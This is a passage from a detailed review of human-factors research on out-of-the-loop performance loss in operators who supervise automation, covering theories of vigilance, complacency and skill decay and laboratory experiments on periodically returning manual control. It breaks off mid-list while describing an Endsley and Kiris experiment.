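# Out-of-the-loop performance loss and the periodic return of control to operators

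## What it means to be out of the loop, and what returning control is meant to do

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the difficulty people have in taking over a task that a machine normally does for them. It arises wherever operators supervise automation instead of doing the work by hand, as in cockpits, power stations, air traffic control rooms and, more recently, cars. They tend to notice failures late and understand less of what is going on, and eventually they lose practice. One proposed remedy is periodic return of control, in which the operator takes back an automated task for a limited time, while the automation is still working, to preserve attention or skill. The US Navy tested the idea for tactical aircraft in the early 1990s.

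### A silent failure

Imagine a flight engineer on a long maritime patrol. Software monitors the temperature and pressure of his engines and corrects small deviations, and his job is to monitor the software. For an hour it corrects everything, and he spends most of that time on fuel and radio messages. Then one oil temperature starts to climb, the software fails to detect it, and no alarm sounds. The engineer has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and run the engine by hand.

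An operator can do badly at noticing a problem, interpreting it or acting on it while doing well at the other two. He may not look at the gauge for several minutes. He may look, but blame the reading on a faulty sensor or assume that the software is already dealing with it. Or he may read the situation correctly and then fumble a procedure he last carried out in training. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) describe nearly the same sequence. They write that an operator who is out of the loop may be slow, or completely unable, to detect the failure, decide whether to intervene and find the right course of action. Their sequence does not include carrying out the action, which depends more on practice than on attention.

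The three losses (late detection, poor understanding, weak execution) need different remedies. A louder alarm helps with detection but does little for the other two. Return-to-manual performance, a common measure of how quickly and accurately an operator does the task after the automation fails, can combine all three. If the engineer needs four minutes to bring the temperature down, an experimenter who times only the whole interval cannot tell whether he noticed the problem late or noticed it at once and spent three minutes working out what was wrong.

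The case is hard because the automation gives no warning when it fails. Immanuel Barshi, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, borrows Sidney Dekker and David Woods's phrase "strong, silent, and wrong" to describe such automation. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, argues that designers cannot prevent every error but can at least keep automation from failing silently. An operator who is alerted to a failure only has to understand it and act, not detect it. Findings about people who respond to a takeover alarm therefore transfer poorly to the engineer, who gets no alarm.

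### Terms for what the operator loses

The understanding at stake is usually called situation awareness. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) uses Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. On the patrol aircraft, perception is seeing that the needle has moved. Understanding is knowing that the oil is overheating and the sensor is fine. Projection is knowing roughly how long the engine can keep running in that state.

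Researchers can test the levels separately by freezing a simulation and asking questions. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, did this with videos of an automated car. Their training example asked which road user was in front of the car (a pedestrian), what in the situation had called for attention (the pedestrian meant to cross), and what would need attention if the video continued (the car might hit the pedestrian). A viewer can get the first question right and the other two wrong. Endsley and Kiris (1995) reported something similar in people who monitor passively, who keep the low-level information but lose their understanding of what it means.

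The engineer can be slow to look for two reasons. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, even when they have nothing else to do. The other is automation complacency, which means checking the automation less often than its actual reliability warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. It is better to define complacency by checking than by excessive trust, as some writers do, because an experimenter can count glances at a gauge but can only ask people about trust.

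A count of glances is meaningful only relative to automation reliability, the share of events that the automation handles correctly. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in ten million hours of use, and say that operators tend to overtrust them. If the engineer's software were that reliable, glancing at the gauges every quarter of an hour might be a sensible way to divide his attention, but he could still be very late to notice the one failure that came. To call him complacent, someone has to say how often he should have looked, which is hard to determine.

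Degree of automation means how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information through deciding to acting. It is separate from reliability, since a simple warning light can be less reliable than an autopilot. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, describe a continuum from total manual control to total automation, which they divide using a borrowed ten-level scale. At level six, the machine displays a pending action and waits for the pilot's consent. At level nine, it carries out a series of operations that the pilot can watch but cannot change. The engineer's software acts without his consent, but he can still overrule it, so it falls between these two levels.

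### In, on and out of the loop

"Loop" most likely comes from control engineering, where a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the result. Merat and colleagues trace one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described situations in which a computer directs the planes and leaves the controller out. The phrase then drifted. Some writers meant that the operator's hands were off the controls, others that his mind was elsewhere. A working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan found that even its own members disagreed about what the loop was, and eventually settled on definitions for driving:

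- In the loop: in physical control of the vehicle and monitoring the situation.
- On the loop: not in physical control, but monitoring.
- Out of the loop: not monitoring, whether or not in physical control.

Barshi gives more everyday examples. Someone driving a car with a manual gearbox through rush-hour traffic is in the loop. Someone who sets the timer on a coffee machine and goes to bed is out of the loop, which is fine because nothing depends on his staying awake. If he sat up all night to supervise the machine, ready to step in if it went wrong, he would be on the loop. The engineer's job is to be on the loop, and that position is hard to maintain. He starts the hour on the loop and drifts out of it without anything on the flight deck changing.

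Under the last line of the definition, a person who has his hand on the throttle but is thinking about something else is also out of the loop, so handing a task back does not by itself put anyone in the loop. It gives the operator work that is difficult to do without looking, so he will probably look, but he may not. Merat and colleagues also insist that the three positions are regions on a continuum of engagement, not separate states.

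Their advice on measurement is less satisfactory. They want to separate the situations that put a driver out of the loop from the consequences of being there, yet they allow researchers to assume that a driver is out of the loop if he responds to an impending collision worse than he would in manual driving. Being out of the loop then cannot explain the poor response, because the poor response is the evidence for it. They also say researchers should check the driver's monitoring, for instance by tracking his gaze, and experiments that do so deserve more weight than those that rely on the poor response alone.

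### Minutes and months

Attention and awareness can fade within a single watch. Raja Parasuraman and three co-authors reported that after about 20 minutes under automation, people in a simulated flight task were noticeably worse at catching engine faults that the automation missed (in Morrison, ed. (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of Navy-sponsored papers). Skill decay, the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice, takes weeks or months.

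Losing track of what a system is doing and losing the skill to control it can each happen without the other. After 20 inattentive minutes, the engineer still knows everything he knew about engines, and he will deal with the fault as well as he ever did once someone tells him where to look. A colleague who has watched the same software conscientiously for a year without touching the controls might spot the fault immediately but handle it badly.

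Writers on automation often list these troubles together and then propose one cure for all of them. Parasuraman and colleagues name loss of system awareness and degradation of manual skills as distinct difficulties. In the same passage they report proposals that flexible automation would help with workload, vigilance, skill levels and involvement, though they acknowledge that evidence for its efficacy was scarce. The guidelines in Morrison show how easily short-term and long-term effects can be confused. One of them states that short cycles of automation have "no negative consequences for manual task skills". The experiment behind it consisted of ten minutes of manual work, ten minutes with one task automated and ten more of manual work. It tested for an automation deficit, a temporary drop in manual performance just after a task has passed from the machine to the operator, and found none.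 That result is useful for understanding the first minutes after a handover, but half an hour is too short to show anything about skill in the ordinary sense.

A remedy for one kind of loss may not necessarily help with the other. Ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a patrol might well make the engineer more alert. Whether it keeps him proficient depends on how many such spells he gets in a year and whether they include anything difficult, since running an engine that is working normally is not practice at recovering one that is malfunctioning. A demanding simulator session every month may maintain his manual skill but do nothing for his attention an hour into a quiet flight.

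### What counts as a periodic return

The simplest form of periodic return follows a fixed schedule. In one schedule that Morrison describes, participants had one of three tasks automated for 40 minutes, did all three by hand for 10, and then had the automation again for another 40. The automation was still available during the manual period, which was meant to test whether participants would supervise it better once it resumed.

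An emergency takeover differs from a periodic return, although the operator may perform the same actions in both. In an emergency, the automation has failed at an unplanned moment, possibly without a signal, and it cannot take the task back if the operator struggles. In a periodic return, the moment is planned, the system is healthy, and the automation can resume. An engineer who manages ten scheduled minutes smoothly has shown that he can run a healthy engine when told to, but not that he would catch a silent fault. A fair test of periodic return has to let the automation fail later, unannounced, and compare operators who were given the task back with operators who never were.

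Periodic return also differs from moving tasks to relieve workload, though both are commonly called adaptive automation. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, sort systems by who changes the division of labour. In static automation the division stays fixed, apart from the operator switching a mode on or off. In adaptable automation the operator decides when a task changes hands. In adaptive automation the system itself changes who does what during operation, in response to a trigger such as a clock, a run of poor performance or a brain measure. These categories don't cover the purpose of the change, so a periodic return could be adaptable or adaptive. The engineer might take the engines back himself every hour, or the software might hand them over.

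Managing workload can conflict with preventing complacency. Vogl and colleagues describe a system that takes on more of the work when the pilot's workload is too high and gives some back when it is low, to keep him engaged. Giving work back to an idle pilot is close to a periodic return of control, but complacency mostly affects busy people. The engineer missed his gauge because he was occupied with fuel and radio. A system built to relieve workload would leave the engines with the software while he was busy, even though he had stopped checking them. Returning the task then would deliberately add to his workload to improve his supervision later, and a crew in contact with an enemy may not be able to take on the extra work.

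Military aircraft also limit the remedy in other ways. Some functions cannot be returned to a person at all. Parasuraman and colleagues cite experimental aircraft so unstable that they need second-by-second control inputs, which no pilot can supply. They also suspected that the low workload and boredom reported from automated airliners would trouble military crews less, except on long-haul transports such as the C-5 and C-141. They wrote that in 1990, before crews of remotely piloted aircraft routinely spent whole shifts in front of a screen, and it now seems to apply to fighters. The engineer on patrol is more like the transport crew, because he has long quiet stretches and then a fault that he has to handle himself.

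### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can explain why watching should be harder than doing, and so which tasks should suffer most, but it does not give the size of the effect. Laboratory experiments can establish cause because the experimenter decides who gets the task back, though they cover only minutes or hours and many of the participants are not pilots. Pooling many experiments shows whether an effect holds beyond one task and one laboratory. Studies of working professionals cover the months and years over which skill fades, but pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways from those who do not. Accident and incident records prove that these failures happen in service and show their consequences. They cannot give a rate, because people rarely report the times when an operator noticed a problem and dealt with it.

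## Theories of why monitoring fails and why doing the task might help

The idea of handing a working task back to its operator is older than the Navy's experiments. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, suggested in one sentence of *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of automated plants might take hands-on control for a short period in each shift. She added that anyone who found this laughable would have to provide simulator practice instead. The rest of her short paper explains why operators would need the practice. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She based her argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, but most later theories develop some part of it.

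### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with a designer who considers operators slow and unreliable. The designer automates every part of the job that he can specify and leaves the rest to the operator. The remaining work is usually watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over a process requires practice. An experienced operator can move it smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Bainbridge points out that the finer parts of the skill, how far to move a control and when, deteriorate most without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice. If the temperature then swings after he has touched the controls, he can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own overcorrection.

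An operator's knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute because much of it means little to students without practical exercises. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations of operators would not have.

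An operator takes over from the automation only when something is wrong, so he has to handle unusual cases while out of practice. He also starts without the running picture of the process that Bainbridge calls "working storage". This picture consists of the predictions and decisions an operator has already made from the readings, not the readings themselves. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. Someone who has to take over an automated plant within a minute has to act on very little information.

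Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She concludes that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible. That seems too strong, since a vigilance decrement reduces detection without eliminating it. Even if monitoring is only difficult, she is right that someone still has to notice when an automatic alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer has the job because it can decide faster and use more information than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

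Bainbridge suggested hands-on control in a passage on long-term knowledge, as a way to preserve skill. She did not claim that a period of manual control would make anyone a better monitor for the rest of the shift. Navy researchers later investigated that question. For monitoring she recommended alarms, and she warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Periodic return avoids that problem because it gives the operator something to do without making the automation appear to fail. Some operators seem to want manual control. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

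### Time on watch and wandering minds

Military crews do similar monitoring work. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press chapter on armoured-vehicle crews, much of their work before any action consists of watching for events that might require them to mobilise. People are poorly suited to this, particularly after disrupted sleep. If time on watch is the only problem, the crew needs relief. Returning a task to them would help only by giving them a change of activity, and rotating the watch should help at least as much.

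Gouraud and colleagues note in their 2017 review that many studies have found monitoring stressful and mentally demanding. If operators detect less because this effort tires them, extra manual work could make their detection worse. But Gouraud and colleagues doubt that vigilance theories can explain why people's minds wander more under automation. They cite an experiment in which pilots flew simulated approaches and occasionally answered questions about what they were thinking. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots had no interaction with the system, they tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead.

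In this literature, mind wandering means having thoughts unrelated to the task. A person whose mind is wandering is partly cut off from his surroundings, so the engineer on patrol might look at the oil temperature gauge and not register the reading. The 2017 review proposed that reliable automation makes operators complacent, and that complacency frees attention, which then drifts to private concerns. It left open whether the causation might run the other way.

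Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested part of this on sixteen volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. Each supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of encounters in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, volunteers answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. The autopilot's reliability had no detectable effect on how often volunteers reported such thoughts, even though they trusted the reliable version more.

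This is only mild evidence against the proposed chain from reliability to complacency to wandering. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and an autopilot that errs once in thirteen encounters is still very unreliable by aviation standards. The volunteers also had to acknowledge each manoeuvre with a click, so none of them was purely watching. The rise over time is the firmer result. If monitors miss things because their minds wander, any absorbing change should help them with every gauge on the panel. But minds wander more during easy and familiar tasks, so ten minutes of manually holding a healthy engine steady may do little for someone who has done it for twenty years.

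Time on watch and time since the operator last acted usually increase together. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, separated the two by having twelve people supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge each significant change it made, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between changes. Participants responded more slowly after long gaps, even when the analysis accounted for time on watch. They explored the display less both after long gaps and later in the session, but blinks, eyelid opening and other eye measures distinguished the effect of long gaps from that of time on watch.

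The experiment had only twelve participants, all aged 24 to 31, so it offers weak support for a theory. The analysis of responses also left out the trials in which participants gave no answer, about a tenth of the total, although these most closely resemble missed failures. If the result holds up, a period of manual control could help even an engineer who has been on watch for hours, simply because he has done something recently.

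### What an operator learns by doing

Manual control may also give the operator information that watching does not. He has to plan and choose between responses when he runs a process by hand, but monitoring only requires him to scan the readings and compare them with what he has learned to expect. If the engineer controls the oil temperature himself, he opens the cooler a little, expects the needle to drop, and learns something about the engine if it doesn't. He could watch the software make the same adjustment without forming any expectation.

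This shift from active to passive processing resembles Bainbridge's point about working storage. She also cites memory research suggesting that people remember data better the more they have processed it for meaning, and wonders whether an operator might learn less about a plant from a display so clear that he doesn't have to think. On this account, an operator who spends a period controlling the engines manually refreshes his understanding of them but learns nothing about the fuel, and his understanding goes out of date as conditions change. A rest would leave it further out of date, because the engines keep changing while he is away.

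Active control does not always improve performance, however. Bainbridge reports that Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young found overall control performance was better under manual control when people had a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. An operator who learns a great deal about one system by running it may have little attention left for the others.

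Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If an engine starts to run hot, the software opens the cooler further and the temperature gauge stays steady. The gauge rises only once the cooler is fully open, which leaves the engineer little time to respond. An engineer controlling the cooler himself would have noticed that he kept having to open it further. Handing the task back therefore restores the lost feedback, but only while he has the controls. A display of how much the software is compensating might provide the same feedback without a handover, so periodic return is easier to replace if the problem is lost feedback than if it is one of the other mechanisms.

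A less obvious candidate is the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied it in people supervising a simulated aircraft. To avoid a conflict, a participant chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it. At successive levels of automation, the computer took over more of these steps, until the participant only observed. To measure the sense of agency, the experimenters used intentional binding, the tendency to judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, participants' estimates of the interval lengthened as automation increased, a sign that the action and its effect seemed less closely connected. Participants also reported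 feeling less responsible for the manoeuvre.

The pattern is different with continuous control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had sixty adults follow a moving target with a joystick while a computer, without their knowledge, removed some of their error. Participants felt more in control when the computer removed a third of the error than when it removed none. The feeling began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90%, so people can feel in control even when a computer is doing most of the steering.

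Both experiments measured the feeling of control, not the detection of failures, so it is still a conjecture that a weak sense of agency leads operators to miss faults. If it does, a small continuous share of the task might be enough to keep the engineer involved, and he may not need the whole task back. But if not, a small share could be worse than none, because he would feel in control of an engine he was barely affecting.

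### Complacency as a division of attention

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency as a result of how people divide attention between tasks. The engineer has to do the fuel and radio work himself, while the engines seem to run without his help. He therefore attends to the fuel and radio first and gives the engine gauges whatever attention is left.

This explains a result that vigilance theory cannot. In the early experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe as the first evidence of complacency, people who also had to track a target and manage fuel became much worse at catching the automation's failures on the engine gauges, while people who only supervised the gauges did not. Boredom and fatigue should have affected the second group at least as much. Other experiments have found that operators look at the underlying readings less often when automation is working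 than when they control the system manually.

If divided attention is the cause, a period of manual control works by making the engineer give the engines higher priority. His attention is still limited, so looking at the engines more often may leave less of it for the fuel. A rest doesn't change his priorities, so he would return with the same reasons for neglecting one of his three tasks.

### What an ideal monitor would miss

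Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to inferring complacency from missed signals. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes them as saying that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with many displays can look at only one at a time. Even if he divides his glances as well as possible, each gauge goes unwatched most of the time, and he will miss some faults that appear and disappear between glances.

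Suppose that a fault shows on a gauge for 10 seconds and then disappears, and that the engineer glances at the gauge exactly every 30 seconds. The fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two glances. He sees it only if it begins in the last 10 seconds before a glance, so he catches one fault in three. More generally, if a fault stays visible for *d* seconds and he looks every *T* seconds, with instantaneous glances that never fail to register what is there, then

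P(detection) = *d*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1.

An experimenter who saw only that the operator had missed two faults in three would probably call him complacent. But to catch every fault, he would have to check the gauge every 10 seconds. If each glance took one second, this would take a tenth of his time, and ten such gauges would take all of it. Whether checking every 30 seconds is often enough depends on how common the faults are, how serious a missed one is and what else he has to do.

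The oil temperature on the patrol aircraft keeps climbing, so the engineer can't miss it in this way, but he can notice it late. If he glanced at the gauge every 30 seconds, he would be 15 seconds late on average and 30 at worst. If he took in nothing on half of his glances because he was thinking about something else, the average would rise to 45 seconds. A delay of several minutes suggests that he looked much less often than every 30 seconds or took in very little when he did. An eye tracker can help distinguish these possibilities because it counts glances, though it cannot show directly what he took in.

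*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model for estimating how often an ideal operator would look at each task in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, and people who had used constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. If so, at least those people can still be called complacent despite the objection. But it is surprising that reliability doesn't affect the best strategy, since an operator normally gains less from checking a system that rarely fails. The result presumably depends on the penalties the modellers chose.

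Better fault detection after a periodic return to manual control doesn't show that the operator's earlier monitoring schedule was a mistake. If a manual spell leads the engineer to look every 20 seconds instead of every 30, he will catch half of the faults that last 10 seconds instead of a third, but he may now miss more faults on the fuel panel.

### A network that learns to do nothing

Most of these explanations are verbal, and it is hard to say exactly what they predict. Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky produced a computational one in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). A connectionist model is a network of simple units that learns through small changes to the strengths of the connections between them. On this view, complacency is a learned habit of not responding. When a gauge moves and the software corrects it, the operator's right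 response is to do nothing, and each repetition weakens the link between the signal and the action. During a manual period, the operator must again respond to the same signal, and the link recovers.

A calculation much simpler than their model shows the logic. Let *w* be the strength of the link between an engine signal and the engineer's response, from 0 (he never responds) to 1 (he always does). After each event, *w* moves a tenth of the way towards a target, which is 1 if he had to act and 0 if the software acted for him:

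new *w* = *w* + 0.1 × (target − *w*)

If *w* starts at 1, it falls to 0.12 after the software handles twenty events, then rises to 0.69 after he handles ten himself. A short manual spell can undo much of a longer automated one because the rule changes the link fastest when it is furthest from its target. Another twenty automated events reduce *w* to 0.08, so the manual spells have to recur. The change depends on the number of events, not on elapsed time, so a manual spell in which no gauge moves would teach him nothing.

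A rule like this does not depend on boredom, fatigue or misplaced trust. However, it settles around a level set by the automation's average reliability, so it has no obvious way to produce a separate effect of variable reliability. Farrell and Lewandowsky report that their full model does reproduce that effect, along with basic complacency, the effect of task complexity and the benefit of intermittently returning control, which an experiment had demonstrated in 1996. Researchers already knew these results when the model appeared. Matching them shows that learned non-response is enough to explain them, but several of the other mechanisms also predict that people will monitor better after a period of manual control.

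### Telling the mechanisms apart

Many of these theories predict some improvement when operators get the task back, so an experiment that only compares these operators with operators who did not get it back cannot show which theory is right. The theories make different predictions about whether a rest would work as well, whether the benefit would spread to tasks the operator did not take back, and how long it would last.

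| Mechanism | Would a rest work as well? | Would other monitored tasks benefit? | When would the benefit fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Yes | Yes | Within about half an hour back on watch |
| Mind wandering | Probably, if it relieves the monotony | Yes | Gradually, over tens of minutes |
| Passive processing | No | Only closely connected ones | As the state of the system changes |
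| Lost feedback | No | No | As soon as the automation resumes |
| Weakened sense of agency | No | Probably not | Probably soon after the automation resumes |
| Divided attention | No | No, and they may suffer | As other tasks reclaim attention |
| Learned non-response | No | Only those with similar signals | As the automation handles more events |
| Skill decay | No | Only those that use the same skill | Over weeks or months |

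These entries are inferences from the mechanisms. The row on agency is the least certain, because experiments have measured the feeling of agency for individual actions and not over the period after a handover.

A reasonable test would divide engineers into four groups partway through a simulated patrol. One group would run the engines by hand for ten minutes, another would run the fuel system by hand, a third would rest, and the last would carry on as before. The experimenter would then introduce silent faults in both systems, some after five minutes and some after thirty. If the rested group did as well as the others, a commander with spare crew should rotate the watch and leave the engines with the software. If the engine group caught more engine faults but missed more fuel faults, running the engines by hand would only have shifted their attention from the fuel system to the engines.

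If operators monitor poorly because they have learned not to respond, the number of events should matter rather than the time that passes. To test this, two groups could each spend ten minutes on manual control, one with many deviations to correct and the other with hardly any. If only the busy group monitored better afterwards, that would favour learning, although the busy group would also have been less bored. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter could vary how many deviations the software handled once it took over again. If learning is responsible, the habit of responding should fade faster when the software handles more of them.

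To test for skill decay, researchers have to follow operators over months, tell them about a fault so they don't have to detect it, and measure how well they handle it.

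## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

### Controlling first, watching later

If an operator learns something by controlling a system that he can't learn by watching it, he should still monitor it better after handing it over than someone who has only watched. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested this with eighteen students who either steered a cursor on a screen or watched an autopilot steer it. Their earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*, describes what appears to be the same experiment more fully.

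The task was to keep a cursor on a target that moved across the screen along a partly predictable path. The cursor normally responded to the stick with a mixture of speed and acceleration, but from time to time it abruptly began responding almost entirely with acceleration. This made it harder to control, because whoever was steering had to anticipate much further ahead. No alarm signaled the change. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed it, and if they hadn't done so within six seconds, the cursor gradually returned to normal.

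One group of six steered for three days and then watched for three. Another group watched first and then steered, and the last group watched on all six days. Kessel and Wickens combined accuracy and speed into a single score:

score = 10 × *A* − *t*

Here *t* is the average detection time in seconds, and *A* is a measure of accuracy that accounts for false alarms. *A* is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A student with an *A* of 0.9 who took three seconds on average would score 6.

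Students who steered detected the changes sooner and more accurately than students who watched. When the students who had steered switched to watching, they scored higher than students who had started by watching. Familiarity with the laboratory doesn't seem to explain this, because the group that only watched did no better in its last three days than in its first three. Students who watched first had a small advantage on their first day of tested steering, but it disappeared by the second day and may have been due to chance.

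Each group had only six students, but the result is encouraging for periodic return because the benefit of steering lasted into later days. However, the first group had steered for three days before it watched at all. By then each student had met roughly 150 changes in the test trials alone (15 trials a day, with about five changes in each, over two days). Their experience resembles that of an engineer who ran engines by hand for years before the software arrived. The result is weaker evidence about an engineer who takes back a healthy engine for ten minutes, since he would get no practice at recognising a fault.

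Kessel and Wickens suspected that the steering students felt the change through the hand. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, reports that they later tested this with a joystick that offered no resistance, and that students using it detected failures just as well. A loose stick still gives some sense of where the hand is, so the test doesn't completely rule out the idea. A person in control can also test a suspicion by nudging the stick.

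### Pilots who missed failures while flying by hand

Ephrath and Curry reported in 1977 that controlling a system by hand can make people worse at spotting its failures. As Gawron describes the experiment, fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility, while an autopilot flew both axes of the approach, one of them, or neither. The pilots took longer to detect a failure on an axis they were flying by hand, and they missed failures only on such an axis.

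In 1981, William Rouse proposed a way to reconcile the two results. He suggested that controlling should help if it provides cues to the failure and leaves enough attention to use them, but that otherwise it only adds work. Following a dot across a screen is fairly simple, but landing on instruments in gusty wind can take up nearly all of a pilot's attention. The suggestion is plausible, although Rouse made it after both results were known. The two experiments also differed in their participants and in the failures they used, so workload may not be the whole explanation.

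The kind of extra work also seems to matter. In another experiment that Gawron reviews, Wickens and Kessel gave people a second task, either mental arithmetic or more tracking. The arithmetic harmed detection among people who were monitoring, and the tracking harmed it among people who were steering. The engineer's fuel calculations might therefore interfere more with watching the engines than with running them by hand. If so, handing the engines back to him during paperwork could do less harm than it seems, and handing them back while he is operating other controls could do more.

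Detection also depends heavily on how a failure looks. In 1968, Vreuls and colleagues had pilots fly simulated final approaches and made the autopilot fail in several ways. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift by a quarter of a degree per second. Without a warning light, they took on average 15.7 seconds to notice the first kind of failure and 7.2 seconds for the second. Beringer and Harris found a much wider range of response times in 1997 among 24 pilots in a simulator. Every pilot responded to a runaway roll within five seconds, but responses to a slow drift in the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level, took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes. The engineer's oil temperature, which climbs slowly and without an alarm, is more like the drifting indicator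 than the runaway roll.

### Constant and variable reliability

Most later experiments on complacency derive from one that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993. They used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer simulation in which a person tracks a target, manages fuel and monitors gauges at the same time. Participants tracked the target and managed the fuel by hand. Automation monitored the gauges and corrected most faults, and participants had to catch the faults it missed.

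For some participants, the automation had constant reliability, correcting either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults. For others, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant automation caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those with variable automation caught about four in five. Average reliability can't explain the difference. The variable automation corrected 72% of faults on average, between the constant levels of 87.5% and 56%, but its users did far better than either constant group.

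Another surprising result is that the two constant groups performed about equally badly, since someone whose automation misses seven of every 16 faults has good reason to keep looking. Perhaps people settle into a routine when the automation behaves the same way for half an hour, even if it behaves poorly, and a change in its behaviour disturbs that routine. If so, periodic return might work partly because it breaks up a uniform stretch of automation, regardless of what the operator learns during manual control. Making the automation itself less predictable would be a poor substitute because, as Bainbridge argued, operators stop trusting a machine deliberately made to fail.

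A low detection rate also needs to be compared with the rate for manual work. According to Gawron, Parasuraman and co-authors summarised a study in 1996 in which people doing all three tasks by hand detected 70% of engine faults. When the gauges were automated, they detected fewer than 40%, and pilots detected fewer than 60%. People therefore missed about 30% of faults even when they had full responsibility for the gauges, so only the additional misses should be attributed to automation.

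Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, compared alarms at four constant levels of reliability and tracked where people looked. Their 65 engineering students practised the task battery for ten minutes and then worked for three ten-minute blocks. Each block contained 16 gauge faults, which each disappeared after ten seconds if not reset. One group had no alarm. In the other four, an alarm signalled 69%, 75%, 87.5% or 94% of the faults, but students still had to find the right gauge and reset it themselves.

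| Faults the alarm signalled | Faults it missed, per block | Share of missed faults that students caught |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 5 | 75% |
| 75% | 4 | 71% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% |
| 94% | 1 | 51% |

The trend, which looks like growing complacency, was not statistically significant. The most reliable alarm missed one fault per block, so the 51% at the bottom of the table appears to mean 20 of 39 faults caught. Even if the trend is real, it may be harmless. If each look takes in all four gauges, the simple sampling formula, *P* = *d*/*T*, implies that a person who catches 51% of ten-second faults looks about every 20 seconds, and one who catches 75% looks about every 13. An operator with two other tasks should look less often at gauges that have a better alarm. By the third block, the student and alarm together caught about the same number of faults in all four groups.

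The students with the best alarm underestimated its reliability, putting it at 87% when it was 94%. Yet eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at the gauges than students with worse alarms. An experimenter who measured complacency by asking about trust would have concluded that these students were slightly too suspicious of the alarm.

### A single failure

Even the best alarm in that experiment missed a fault every ten minutes, far more often than an operator would expect in real use. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, near either the beginning or the end. Only about half of the people who were also tracking and managing fuel noticed the failure. Fewer noticed it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

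This is closer to the engineer's position than anything described so far, and the drop over half an hour resembles a vigilance decrement. But by the end of the session a participant had both been watching for longer and seen the automation succeed many more times, so it is hard to tell which caused a late miss. Long watching would call for relief from the watch, whereas repeated success would call for giving operators some experience of the automation failing, or of doing its job themselves.

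A person can experience only one first failure, so an experimenter gets a single yes-or-no result from each participant. The design therefore requires many participants, which is why most experimenters let the automation fail repeatedly instead.

### What happens to understanding

The experiments so far measured whether people noticed a failure. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris asked in 1995 what happens when people have to take over the decisions themselves. Participants worked through a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control the participant kept:

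- He made every decision without help.
- The system offered advice and he decided.
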